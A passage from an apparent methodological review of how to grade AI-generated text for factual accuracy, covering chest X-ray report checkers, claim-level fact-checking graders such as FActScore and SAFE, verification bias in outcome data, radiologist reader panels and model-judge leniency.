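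The test included 219 lesions in chest X-rays, colonoscopy images and other scans. Nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions. When the lesion was removed, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. None reported a finding when shown a blank grey image, so the question alone did not produce these answers.

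Some of the lesions may not have been fully erased. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist reviewed 36 erased images, each in their own specialty, and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the 20 images the reviewers accepted as free of it, so incomplete erasure explains only part of the result.

A checking model that infers a lesion from the surrounding tissue will approve false findings that a report-writing model inferred in the same way.

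Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. It reported the finding as absent on 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the control images, a gap of 75.8 percentage points. But on unedited pairs of colonoscopy images, with and without a polyp, it did no better than its base model. It also missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax in a new set of X-rays, probably because its training data contained very few. A large gap on edited images is therefore weak evidence that a model performs well on unedited ones.

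The method also works only for findings with a clear outline. An enlarged heart has no separate area to fill in, and the researchers excluded 623 diffuse findings on chest X-rays.

### Fact-checking individual statements

RadRef gives a whole report one score, while other systems identify the statements that need correcting. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) use an image classifier to score nine findings and a small language model to flag where the report conflicts with those scores.

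The researchers built their test so that the language model had to use both the report and the classifier's score. Each group of four cases pairs two reports, one that asserts a finding and one that does not, with a high and a low score for that finding. Each report and each score appears in one consistent pair and one inconsistent pair, so a model that ignores either input gets exactly half right. The trained model classified 98.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searches for keywords and negations. But the researchers defined the correct answers by the classifier's scores, so the 98.5% measures how well the model compares a report with those scores. When the classifier is wrong, the model can flag a correct statement.

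In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) also check the location of a finding. Their model receives an X-ray and a finding from the machine's report, and predicts whether the finding is real and where it is. To train it, they took findings from radiologists' reports and made false versions by reversing them ("edema" to "no edema"), changing their location or replacing them with one that the report did not contain. The model told real findings from false ones with 90% to 94% accuracy.

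They also calculated error scores for seven report-writing systems on four datasets, once with their model and once with the human annotations. The two sets of scores had a concordance of 0.997. But the published scores are averages over many X-rays, which can match even when individual judgements don't, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected findings cancel out. The accuracy of 90% to 94% is more relevant to deciding whether to trust a particular sentence. Even that may be optimistic, since a finding chosen at random is often easier to reject than a plausible mistake by a report-writing system.

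Some systems also correct the report. The method in *CheXPoT* (2026) removes claims the image does not support and rewrites the rest. In *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking Model-guided LLMs*, Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood use a language model to reverse a finding or delete its location when their checker's prediction contradicts it. They leave the sentence unchanged if the checker's predictions contradict each other. They report average improvements of 17% to 30%, measured largely by similarity to the human reports or annotations. Their method cannot add findings that the machine's report omits.

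### What a fixed list leaves out

RadRef does check for omissions, but only among its 69 findings. When Schwartz and colleagues used 62 terms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, agreement on omissions fell from 70.2% to 55.7% under the same scoring rule.

RadRef also ignores which side a finding is on and how severe it is. A report on the woman with extensive fluid around her left lung and a slight effusion on the right would get the same RadRef score for pleural effusion whether or not it mentioned the right side. RadRef gives an incidental finding a relevance of 0.09, so a system may get almost no credit for reporting something important that nobody asked about.

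### When the checker learned from reports

Much of the training data for a model that checks images comes from the kind of report the model is supposed to replace as a standard. Lotfinia and colleagues note that the MedGemma models were trained on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR. ReXVal and RadRef's reader study also use MIMIC-CXR. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their checker's training data may have included some of the test cases, which would inflate RadRef's results.

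A radiologist's omission can become an error in Mahmood and colleagues' checker through its training data. When the researchers replace a finding with one that the report did not contain, they label the new finding false. If the patient has that finding and the radiologist left it out, the checker learns to reject a true statement. In the CheXpert sample described earlier, 16 of the 81 patients whose reports did not mention an effusion had one, so labeling an added effusion false would be wrong for about a fifth of such patients.

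A checker trained on incomplete reports can still be useful. With thousands of images that show effusions, it can learn what they look like even if many of the reports don't mention them, and Fytas and colleagues' results for consolidation suggest that this happens.

But a model trained on reports also learns how often radiologists mention a finding. Suppose reports mention 60% of effusions, regardless of size, and the checker learns this rate accurately. Its belief in even the most obvious effusion would be 0.6, so a report that correctly asserted one would lose 0.15 points under RadRef's rule. An optional version of RadRef partly corrects beliefs that are consistently too high or too low for a given finding, and that version's agreement on ReXVal was 76.1%.

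That correction doesn't help if radiologists leave out particular kinds of cases, such as slight effusions. Suppose the four further facts in the running example are of this kind, and the checker has learned to give each of them a belief of 0.1 while giving each of the other six a belief of 1. Before weighting, System A scores 6 × 0.25, or 1.5, and System B scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.65, or −1.1. The less complete report again scores higher, even though the grader never used a reference.

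Comparing the checker with more radiology reports would not reveal this problem, because the reports have the same gaps. Schwartz and colleagues say that RadRef needs testing against independent labels of the images, and a more detailed scan would be better still. In Lim and colleagues' study, CT showed an effusion in 115 patients whose X-ray reports did not mention one. Some of these effusions were probably visible on the X-ray, since AIRead reported effusions in more of the patients than the radiologists did. If a checker assigned a high belief in effusion to many of those 115 patients but to few patients whose CT showed no effusion, it would be detecting effusions that the reports had left out.

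## Checking an answer against documents and later outcomes

A grader can look for documents on the subject of a biography or an answer to a question, since neither comes with an image to check. Most current methods follow the same steps.

1. Split the text into claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for documents that bear on the claim.
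4. Decide whether the documents support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Combine the verdicts, usually by calculating the share of claims that the documents support.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. Nobody can check the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" until step 2 replaces "the film" with *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia's page on Flaherty does not support the claim, but its page on the film does, so the verdict depends on which page the grader finds in step 3.

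### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular with *FActScore*. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check each claim against Wikipedia. Splitting sentences into claims mattered because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's, which could search the web. These percentages exclude biographies that a system declined to write.

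Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions of the check. The best version for each system came within two points of the human score, but no single version was best for every system. One that was 0.1 points off for PerplexityAI overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17.1 points. Even when the overall score is accurate, many verdicts on single claims can be wrong, as with Mahmood and colleagues' X-ray checker.

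SAFE, published in 2024, checks each claim with Google searches, five by default, instead of a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues' method, BAFE, checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if the page does not support the claim. They compared all three methods with the majority verdict of three people who could use the whole internet.

| Method | Agreement with people on 786 claims | Cost per response | Time per response |
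|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

Agreement rates like these are hard to interpret when most claims are true. BAFE later rated between 90% and 95% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies as true. If that is right, a grader that accepted every claim in those biographies would also be correct at least 90% of the time.

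### Errors in splitting and judging

For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE extracted. They found 12.7% incomplete, about half of them because SAFE dropped a condition. On average, SAFE extracted 24.5 claims per response and missed 1.24.

Newer checks of other splitters found fewer errors, although they used different standards. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims and found that one misstated the response and 13 made no sense without their context. *TriQua* (2026) reports errors in the qualifying details of 1.1% to 2.2% of claims, depending on the dataset and which of two language models checked them.

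*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a rarer fault that is harder to notice, in which a language model splitting a text into claims replaces some of the text's content with information from its training. If a biography gives the wrong birth year and the model writes the right one in the claim, the claim passes and the biography gets credit for a fact it got wrong. It is unknown how often this changes a score.

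Some sentences contain nothing to check. As *DecMetrics* (2025) points out, a grader that treats examples and hypothetical cases as factual claims will penalize a system unfairly. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, therefore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

A model can find the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a small open model 293 claims from three fact-checking collections. They first limited its search to passages that human annotators had selected, which made the evidence easy to find. Of the 228 claims with annotator-selected evidence, the model still got 62 wrong, and it had the complete evidence for 56 of those.

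One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A safety rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another rule, meant for claims about who said what, treated "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb of speech and overturned a correct verdict.

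Pavlíček and colleagues then let the model search full collections, including 5.4 million Wikipedia pages. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on one set of Wikipedia claims, from 74% to 57% on the other and from 65% to 36% on claims from the web. On the Wikipedia sets, nearly all the loss came from 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The model had matched that label on 49 of them but now matched it on about 14, mostly because it gave definite verdicts on the others. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since the annotators cannot have read all of Wikipedia. Letting the model search repeatedly took up to nine times as many model calls in the first test and did not reliably improve accuracy in either test.

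Errors of this kind can also affect rankings. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compares automatic rankings of six systems with rankings based on human labels. On average, the best automatic checker put about one of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and the worst about three.

### When the search finds nothing

Documents are incomplete too, which is a serious objection to grading against them. FActScore counts a claim as unsupported whether Wikipedia contradicts it or does not mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found seven that they had judged wrong only because a page did not mention something. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which could easily be true. In three more cases the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the information was on a different page.

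The size of the effect depends on the search. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) asked six models for biographies of the same 183 people and checked the claims against documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The documents supported only 13.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims, and no model scored above 14.1%. Yet InstructGPT, a much older model, had scored 42.5% when people did the checking, and GPT-4o scored over 90% with BAFE. Most of the unsupported claims were therefore probably true, or at least not shown to be false. Jafari and colleagues labeled contradicted claims separately and found far fewer of them.

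How much a failed search reveals depends on how accurate the system is. Let $p$ be the share of its claims that are true, $h$ the chance that the grader finds support for a true claim, and $f$ the chance that it finds apparent support for a false one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{no support found}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

In this invented example, the documents support $h$ = 80% of a system's true claims and $f$ = 5% of its false ones. If half of the system's claims are true, only 17% of its unsupported claims are true, so treating them as false is a reasonable rule. If 90% of its claims are true, 65% of its unsupported claims are true and the rule is usually wrong. A rule that suited the models of 2023 therefore becomes less suitable as models improve.

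Failing to find a claim in a source is stronger evidence against it when the source would normally mention it. Min and colleagues give the example of a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither Faye's page nor the film's page mentions the other, and a film's page usually lists its cast.

The same problem arises in summarization, where the only permitted source is the article. Bao and colleagues had annotators label an addition "benign" if the article did not support it but general knowledge or logic did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only harmful additions counted against it, and seventh when benign ones counted too. Whether the lower rank is fair depends on whether the user wanted only what was in the article.

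### Combining a reference list with a factual note

Reference answers and documents have different gaps, so a grader can use both. An answer key for "What is the largest city in Ohio?" lists Cleveland, which Columbus has since overtaken. A grader with only that key marks "Columbus" wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) introduces a grader called FactForm to catch such cases.

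In FactForm, a language model that sees only the question writes up to three Wikipedia searches and turns the results into a short factual note. Because it hasn't seen the answer being graded, it can't search selectively for support. A judge model then receives the question, the reference answers, the note and the answer. An answer that matches a reference gets full marks. Any other answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge and gives 0.75, 0.5 or 0. A false statement about the thing asked about cuts the score to a quarter. The judge's overall estimate of whether the answer is correct makes up 10% of the final score.

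Feng and colleagues tested this on 998 answers by five older systems, about half of which had already been labeled incorrect. People looked up the facts for 400 of the 998. From this sample, the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

FactForm deducted an average of 0.08 points from correct answers, compared with 0.20 for the best judge that saw only the references. But it gave wrong answers more credit, 0.07 points compared with 0.03. In one case the question was which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale. The reference was 8, but a loosely worded note listed gales as 8 and 9, so the answer "9" scored 0.98. The notes also did not settle 212 of the 998 questions.

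The advantage may depend on the judge model. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, FactForm's average error was 0.071 on the answers that every grader scored, compared with about 0.050 for the judges that saw only the references. That difference could be due to chance, and these were the less disputed answers, where a note helps less.

Missing reference answers can also make a system's stated confidence less accurate. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues chose among several ways of adjusting two models' confidence, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference. This test rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. By that standard, the chosen adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239, but by human judgement they made it 0.103 worse. If a user accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjustments would remove 57 correct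 answers per 100 and only 8 wrong ones. In a repeat on new questions, the adjustments again made the score worse by human judgement, but only by 0.017, which could be due to chance.

### Omissions need an inventory

The methods described so far check what a text says, so they cannot detect what it leaves out. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England in which every claim is true. It explains how she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. To find that gap, a grader needs a list of what the biography should have contained.

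SAFE avoids making such a list by setting a target number of facts. If a response contains $S$ supported facts and the target is $K$, then

$$\text{recall at } K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

With a target of 20, a biography with 20 trivial facts gets full marks, while one with the ten most important facts gets 0.5. Jafari and colleagues add that SAFE's target is the median number of claims in responses from a group of models. The target therefore reflects how much models usually write, not how much a reader needs.

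The alternative is to extract an inventory of facts from documents. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. The first splits both the response and the documents into facts and tests which facts imply which others. With 30 facts in the response and 100 in the documents, that takes 15,900 comparisons. The second uses questions about the documents and compares the answers found in each text. The third and simplest is to ask a language model directly what the response is missing. This simple method performed surprisingly well, but was less robust and gave less detail.

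Matching is hard because a fact in the inventory may follow only from several claims together. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of claims, and a response with 30 claims has more than a billion.

Jafari and colleagues also weight each fact in the inventory by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. Models covered the most important facts better than the full inventory. But coverage also depends on how the inventory was made. GPT-4o mini's biographies covered 9.1% of the facts, and the model that made the inventory was told to list specific or unusual facts and avoid general statements. An ordinary short biography would leave out many such facts.

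If a list of expected points already exists, the grader should look for each point in the response, not only check the claims the response makes. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) made incomplete responses to questions with several correct answers by using half of each reference. GPT-4.1 identified 16% of these responses as incomplete when it split the response into claims and checked each one. It identified 87% when it split the reference and looked for each part in the response, which used about 11% more text. This is close to the best case for splitting the reference, since Zhang had defined completeness by the same reference. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, judges that split the response did better than judges that assessed it as a whole, the opposite of the paper's main result.

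A list of facts drawn from several documents may cover more than a reference written by one person. But someone still has to decide which facts a good answer needs, and if an answer leaves out a fact that none of the documents contains, the grader cannot count it as an omission.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can reveal facts that no document contained when the system gave its answer. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a lung was cancer, a later scan can show whether a nodule grew, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong.

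These checks settle narrower questions than they may seem to. A biopsy identifies the tissue in the sample, but the needle can miss the tumor. Even a biopsy that finds a tumor doesn't show whether the tumor was visible on the original X-ray, so graders can't tell from the biopsy whether leaving the tumor out of the report was careless or unavoidable. A scan a week later is weak evidence about an effusion, which may have appeared or drained in the meantime. A 70% forecast isn't necessarily bad if the event doesn't happen. Graders need many such forecasts to check whether the events happen about 70% of the time.

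Outcomes also take time. Doctors often follow a small lung nodule for two years before they treat it as harmless, and by then the system that reported it may be out of use. Grading only the early outcomes introduces a bias. For example, "Will this happen by 2030?" can often be settled early if the answer is yes, but usually not if it is no. A correct warning can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it, as when a patient gets antibiotics before an early pneumonia spreads.

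The largest problem is that doctors follow up only some patients. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. A system flags 80 of them and 90 patients without cancer. Doctors biopsy 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others.

| | All: cancer | All: no cancer | Biopsied: cancer | Biopsied: no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

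The system's true sensitivity and specificity are 80% and 90%. Among the biopsied patients, its sensitivity appears to be 72/74, or 97%, and its specificity 81/162, or 50%. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. Precision is 47% in both groups because it depends only on the flagged patients. Outcomes, like documents, are therefore better for detecting false findings than omissions.

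In 1983, the statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction. In its simplest form, the biopsied patients represent all similar patients, including those without a biopsy. Dividing the cancers found in each group by the share of that group biopsied gives 2/0.10, or 20, cancers among the unflagged patients and 72/0.90, or 80, among the flagged. The test therefore flagged 80 of 100 cancers, which matches the true sensitivity of 80%.

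The correction works only if the choice of patients for biopsy depends solely on the flag and other recorded facts. In practice, doctors biopsy unflagged patients because something else worries them. If the 83 unflagged patients who had a biopsy included ten with cancer instead of two, the correction would estimate 100 missed cancers instead of 20, and a sensitivity of 44%.

Choosing some of the cases at random avoids this problem. Of the 998 answers in Feng and colleagues' study, people checked all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with another judge and 233 chosen at random from the rest. Each randomly chosen answer counted for more in the results. FactForm's average error was 0.077 with this weighting and would have been 0.146 without it, because disputed answers are harder to grade.

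Random checks are harder to arrange for patients, since no patient should have a biopsy just so that software can be graded. The radiologist's report usually determines who gets a follow-up. If a system reports a nodule that the radiologist did not mention, and no doctor acts on the system's report, there may never be an outcome to check it against. In the running example, System B's four further facts could go unconfirmed for this reason, leaving the outcome data with the same gaps as the reference.

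Lim and colleagues partly avoided this by studying patients who had already had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray, so they didn't use the X-ray report or the software's output to choose whose findings to check. But these were emergency patients whose doctors had wanted a CT scan, and the error rates may differ in patients who seemed well enough not to need one.

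## Asking experts to judge the outputs

Most patients never have the CT scan or biopsy that would settle whether a sentence in their X-ray report is true. Without one, the best check is usually to have specialists judge the AI's report against the images. They can credit a finding that the original report lacks, and they can count the original's errors. But specialists are expensive and often disagree, so the result depends heavily on how researchers organize the work.

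### How to run a panel

1. Choose cases at random from the setting where the system will work. Report any extra group of difficult cases separately.
2. Give each reader the images and everything else the system received, such as earlier films and the reason for the scan.
3. Show the human and machine reports without labels and in random order.
4. Have readers mark each error, its type and its severity, using written definitions.
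5. Have several readers judge each report independently.
6. Decide in advance how to combine their verdicts when they disagree.

Readers need the earlier films because otherwise they can't tell whether "unchanged" is correct. Giving them better evidence than the system had, such as a CT scan, also helps. Readers with only the X-ray would have missed the fluid around the heart in Lim and colleagues' study. Researchers should then separately count findings visible only on CT, so that they don't penalize a system for missing something its input didn't show.

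The human reports serve as a control, because a strict reader finds errors in almost any report. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, which tests a system called MAIRA-X, shows why a control is needed. Readers found critical errors in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports, which the paper compares with 18% for an earlier system, Flamingo-CXR. But it notes that the two studies used different patients and readers, and that the error rate of the original reports in the Flamingo-CXR study is unknown.

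Readers who know which report came from a machine may judge it more harshly or more kindly. Removing the label may not be enough if machine reports have a recognizable style, so researchers can ask readers at the end to guess who wrote each one. Order also matters, because readers use the first report to decide what to look for in the second. If the human report always came first, readers would notice the machine report's omissions more easily than the human report's.

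### Three readers per report

Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic followed most of these steps when they evaluated MAIRA-X, a system they built, on 600 chest X-ray studies. Half the studies matched the mix of patients in the hospital units where the Mayo Clinic plans to use the system. The other half all showed lines or tubes, such as catheters and breathing tubes. Three of nine radiologists judged each report: one of the three most senior, one with intermediate experience and one resident, a doctor still in training.

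The readers saw the current X-rays, any earlier ones and the report, but not who had written it. They corrected errors by changing or deleting a sentence or by adding a missing one, and they rated each error as critical or minor. They were told to ignore style. The paper does not mention randomizing the order.

The "original" reports were edited versions of what the radiologists had written. The researchers had used GPT-4o to clean the reports, and had replaced normal reports of four words or fewer, about 9% of the total, with a standard three-sentence text. This probably made the two kinds of report harder to tell apart. But the cleaning may have introduced some of the errors in the originals, and some originals may rule out a pneumothorax that the radiologist never mentioned.

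After the researchers excluded 39 studies with missing or invalid ratings, they had 1,683 readings of each kind of report.

| Share of readings | Original reports | MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| No critical error | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| No changes needed | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one error in a sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

The originals were better on every measure, and the largest difference in errors was in omissions. Sorting the errors by subject showed that the system was weakest on pneumothorax, which accounted for 18.1% of the critical errors in MAIRA-X's reports and 6.9% of those in the originals. The study doesn't show whether a radiologist who edits a MAIRA-X draft would notice what it leaves out, because the readers were looking for errors and didn't know which reports were drafts.

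### What to do when readers disagree

More than 80% of the errors were marked by only one of the three readers. The number of errors therefore depends mostly on how many readers must agree before something counts as an error.

| An error counts if | Errors in originals | Errors in MAIRA-X reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any reader marked it | 302 | 369 |
| At least two readers marked it | 44 | 74 |
| All three readers marked it | 9 | 9 |

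A count of every mark includes a good deal of personal preference. On one original report, the first reader added a healed arm fracture, the second added that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third changed nothing. A majority vote would ignore both additions, which seems reasonable.

But a majority vote also discards errors that only the most attentive reader noticed. Another original report described a moderate pneumothorax. One reader added that the heart's border had flattened slightly, which raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax. The other two accepted the report as it was. When the three most senior radiologists later reviewed the case, they judged the omission critical.

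That review covered every case in which any reader had marked a critical error, and the three decided by majority. The share of reports free of critical errors rose from 97.0% to 98.8% for the originals and from 95.4% to 96.9% for MAIRA-X. The share with critical errors therefore fell by more than half for the originals and by about a third for MAIRA-X, but the gap between them changed little, from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. A comparison between human and machine reports is more stable than either error rate, as long as the same readers judge both under the same rule.

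The ratio changed more than the gap. MAIRA-X's critical error rate was about 1.5 times that of the originals before the review and 2.6 times afterwards. The gap is the better guide to how many more patients would have a report with a critical error, about 19 in every 1,000 by the later figures. The ratio is less certain because few critical errors remained in the originals.

The review could only lower the error rates, because the senior radiologists didn't look at reports that no reader had flagged. All three had also been readers in the first round, so they were partly reviewing their own verdicts. New reviewers who also saw a random sample of unflagged reports, without knowing which reports had been flagged, would avoid both problems.

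More readers also help. RadRef's study had two readers, but reliable error counts would have required about 12 radiologists. With enough readers, researchers can combine the verdicts using Dawid and Skene's method.

### A scale on which the machine can win

Instead of marking errors, readers can compare the two reports directly. The scale in the *MedGemma Technical Report* has five grades.

| Grade | Findings | Which report would lead to correct treatment |
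|---|---|---|
| Machine much better | Machine report has key findings that the original lacks | Only the machine report |
| Machine better | Machine report has more of the relevant findings | Both |
| Similar | Both have similar findings | Both |
| Original better | Original has more of the relevant findings | Both |
| Original much better | Original has key findings that the machine report lacks | Only the original |

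A separate category covers cases in which neither report would lead to correct treatment.

A chest radiologist used this scale on 306 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologist judged that 81% of MedGemma's reports would lead to the same clinical decision as the original report or a better one. MedGemma's report was at least as good overall for 68% of normal X-rays, but only 49% of abnormal ones.

The 81% counts ties as successes, so a system that copied every original would score close to 100%. The top two grades better show whether a system finds things that radiologists leave out. The scale also measures false findings poorly, because its definitions only compare how many relevant findings each report captures. An invented finding clearly affects the grade only if it would lead to the wrong treatment.

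The reader also knew which report was MedGemma's. The researchers had asked the reader to be neutral, but someone who knows the source could still favor either side, and with only one reader, nobody can measure how much the grades depend on that person. A similar study of Med-Gemini, an earlier and larger system, reported 73% on the same measure. A stricter reader could explain some of the difference between the two results.

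In the running example, System A's report would tie with the radiologist's because it contains the same six facts and the same stock phrase. System B's report would rank above the radiologist's, and would get the top grade if omitting its four additional facts would lead to the wrong treatment. A panel that marked errors would find four omissions and an unsupported comparison in System A's report, and no errors in System B's.

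### Experts agree more about errors than about their severity

For RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues also built a set of 300 CT reports with deliberate errors. A language model rewrote 100 original reports three times each and added up to seven errors, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists independently compared each rewritten report with the original, without knowing which errors the model had added. They recorded each error they found and decided whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

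The two radiologists recorded 1,582 errors in 600 readings, but rated only 29% of them as significant. They agreed fairly well when ranking reports by total number of errors (Kendall's tau of 0.69), but much less when ranking them by number of significant errors (0.40).

Part of this difference may be statistical, because counts of rare events are noisier. But severity also depends on things a report doesn't contain, such as how ill the patient is and what the treating doctor already knows. In the MAIRA-X study, residents tended to rate more errors as critical than senior radiologists did.

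The radiologists in this experiment read only the text. A panel that judges reports against images has to agree on what the images show as well as on how serious each error is. The total number of errors should therefore appear next to the number of critical ones, since another panel might classify different errors as critical.

The low agreement also affects how to interpret automated metrics. RadMatch's count of significant errors had a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists, slightly above the 0.40 between the radiologists themselves. RadMatch therefore agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, but because radiologists often disagree on this task, its severity ratings may still be wrong.

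In a separate check, three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but upheld only 75 of its 100 verdicts that an error was significant. Even the 93.6% is probably somewhat high, because the radiologists saw each decision before they confirmed or corrected it, and it's easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently.

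### Model judges and human panels

A language model can judge thousands of outputs for the price of a few hours of a specialist's time. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether model judges agree with doctors. The task resembled a test of honesty because it measured whether a system admits that it lacks the information to answer.

Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and collected answers from four models. An answer passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it was confident and definite. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, judged 50 of them without knowing which model had written each answer or how the model judges had rated it.

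| Judge | Share of the 50 answers that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| First independent clinician | 70% |
| Second independent clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |

All four models were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Agreement among the models gave little protection against leniency, since the stricter clinician failed about a quarter of the 31 answers that all four passed.

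The choice of judge also affected the ranking. GPT-5.5 failed 14% of its own answers, which put it second of the four models. The other three judges failed 30% of GPT-5.5's answers on average, which put it third. Part of this 16-point gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Adjusting for that left about 11 points, which could still be chance with only 50 conversations.

Deleting information didn't always make a message unanswerable. The 50 answers that doctors judged came from 33 different shortened messages, and Afrasyab considered 14 of these still answerable, so a confident reply to them might have been appropriate. But this doesn't seem to explain why the models were lenient. On the clinical questions that did lack necessary information, the gap between the models' pass rate and the doctors' majority verdict was 29 points, compared with 21 points overall.

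Model judges in radiology can rank reports reasonably well but still miscount the errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' error counts with radiologists' counts for chest X-ray reports. Most judges overcounted errors in reports with fewer than six and undercounted them in reports with more, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

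The judges also had trouble with omissions. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert one to three false findings into some reports and remove one to three findings from others. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted the omissions when a report had more than one. These omissions were the easiest kind to find because the judges had the complete original for comparison.

The information given to a judge also affects its verdict. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six model judges rate answers to general-knowledge questions. Without the answer key, the judges gave high marks to 73.3% of the answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% when they had the key. A key is therefore very useful when it is right and complete.

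Guerra and colleagues also showed judges what other people had supposedly said about the question. This led some judges to rate identical answers higher and others to rate them lower. Model judges, like human readers, should rate answers without seeing anyone else's verdict.

### Correcting a large score with a small panel

Researchers can score every statement with a cheap method, have experts judge a few, and use the expert verdicts to estimate the error in the cheap scores.

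Suppose that a system writes 1,000 statements, of which 600 match the reference and 400 don't. Its measured precision is 60%. Experts check 100 of the 400 unmatched statements, chosen at random, and find that 70 are true. If all 600 matched statements are also true, the estimated precision is

$$\frac{600 + 0.70 \times 400}{1000} = 0.88$$

The sample affects only the unmatched statements, which are 40% of the total, so the 95% margin of error is

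$$1.96 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

The system's precision is therefore about 88%, plus or minus 3.6 points. Experts read only a tenth of the statements, but their judgments raised the estimate by 28 points.

A check like this could test one of Corbière and colleagues' main conclusions. They compared CT report-writing systems with a baseline that gives the same normal report for every scan, and found that most systems made more significant errors than the baseline. They acknowledge that some of the claims they counted as errors may be true findings that the radiologist left out. They calculate that, on two of the datasets, between 43% and 69% of the best-placed system's unmatched claims would have to be acceptable for it to do as well as the baseline. Radiologists could estimate the actual percentage to within about ten percentage points by checking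 100 of those claims against the scans.

The experts have to check a random sample. If they choose the unmatched statements that look most interesting, we learn little about the rest. They also shouldn't know which statements matched the reference, since that could influence their verdicts.

Each system needs its own sample. A system that has learned the local radiologists' habits may make few unmatched statements, most of them wrong, while another system's unmatched statements may be mostly true. Applying the same correction to both would bring back the error the panel was meant to remove.

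The margin above also assumes that the 100 verdicts are independent. Statements from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, because a blurred film or a misread abnormality affects several of them. If $m$ is the number of sampled statements per report and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

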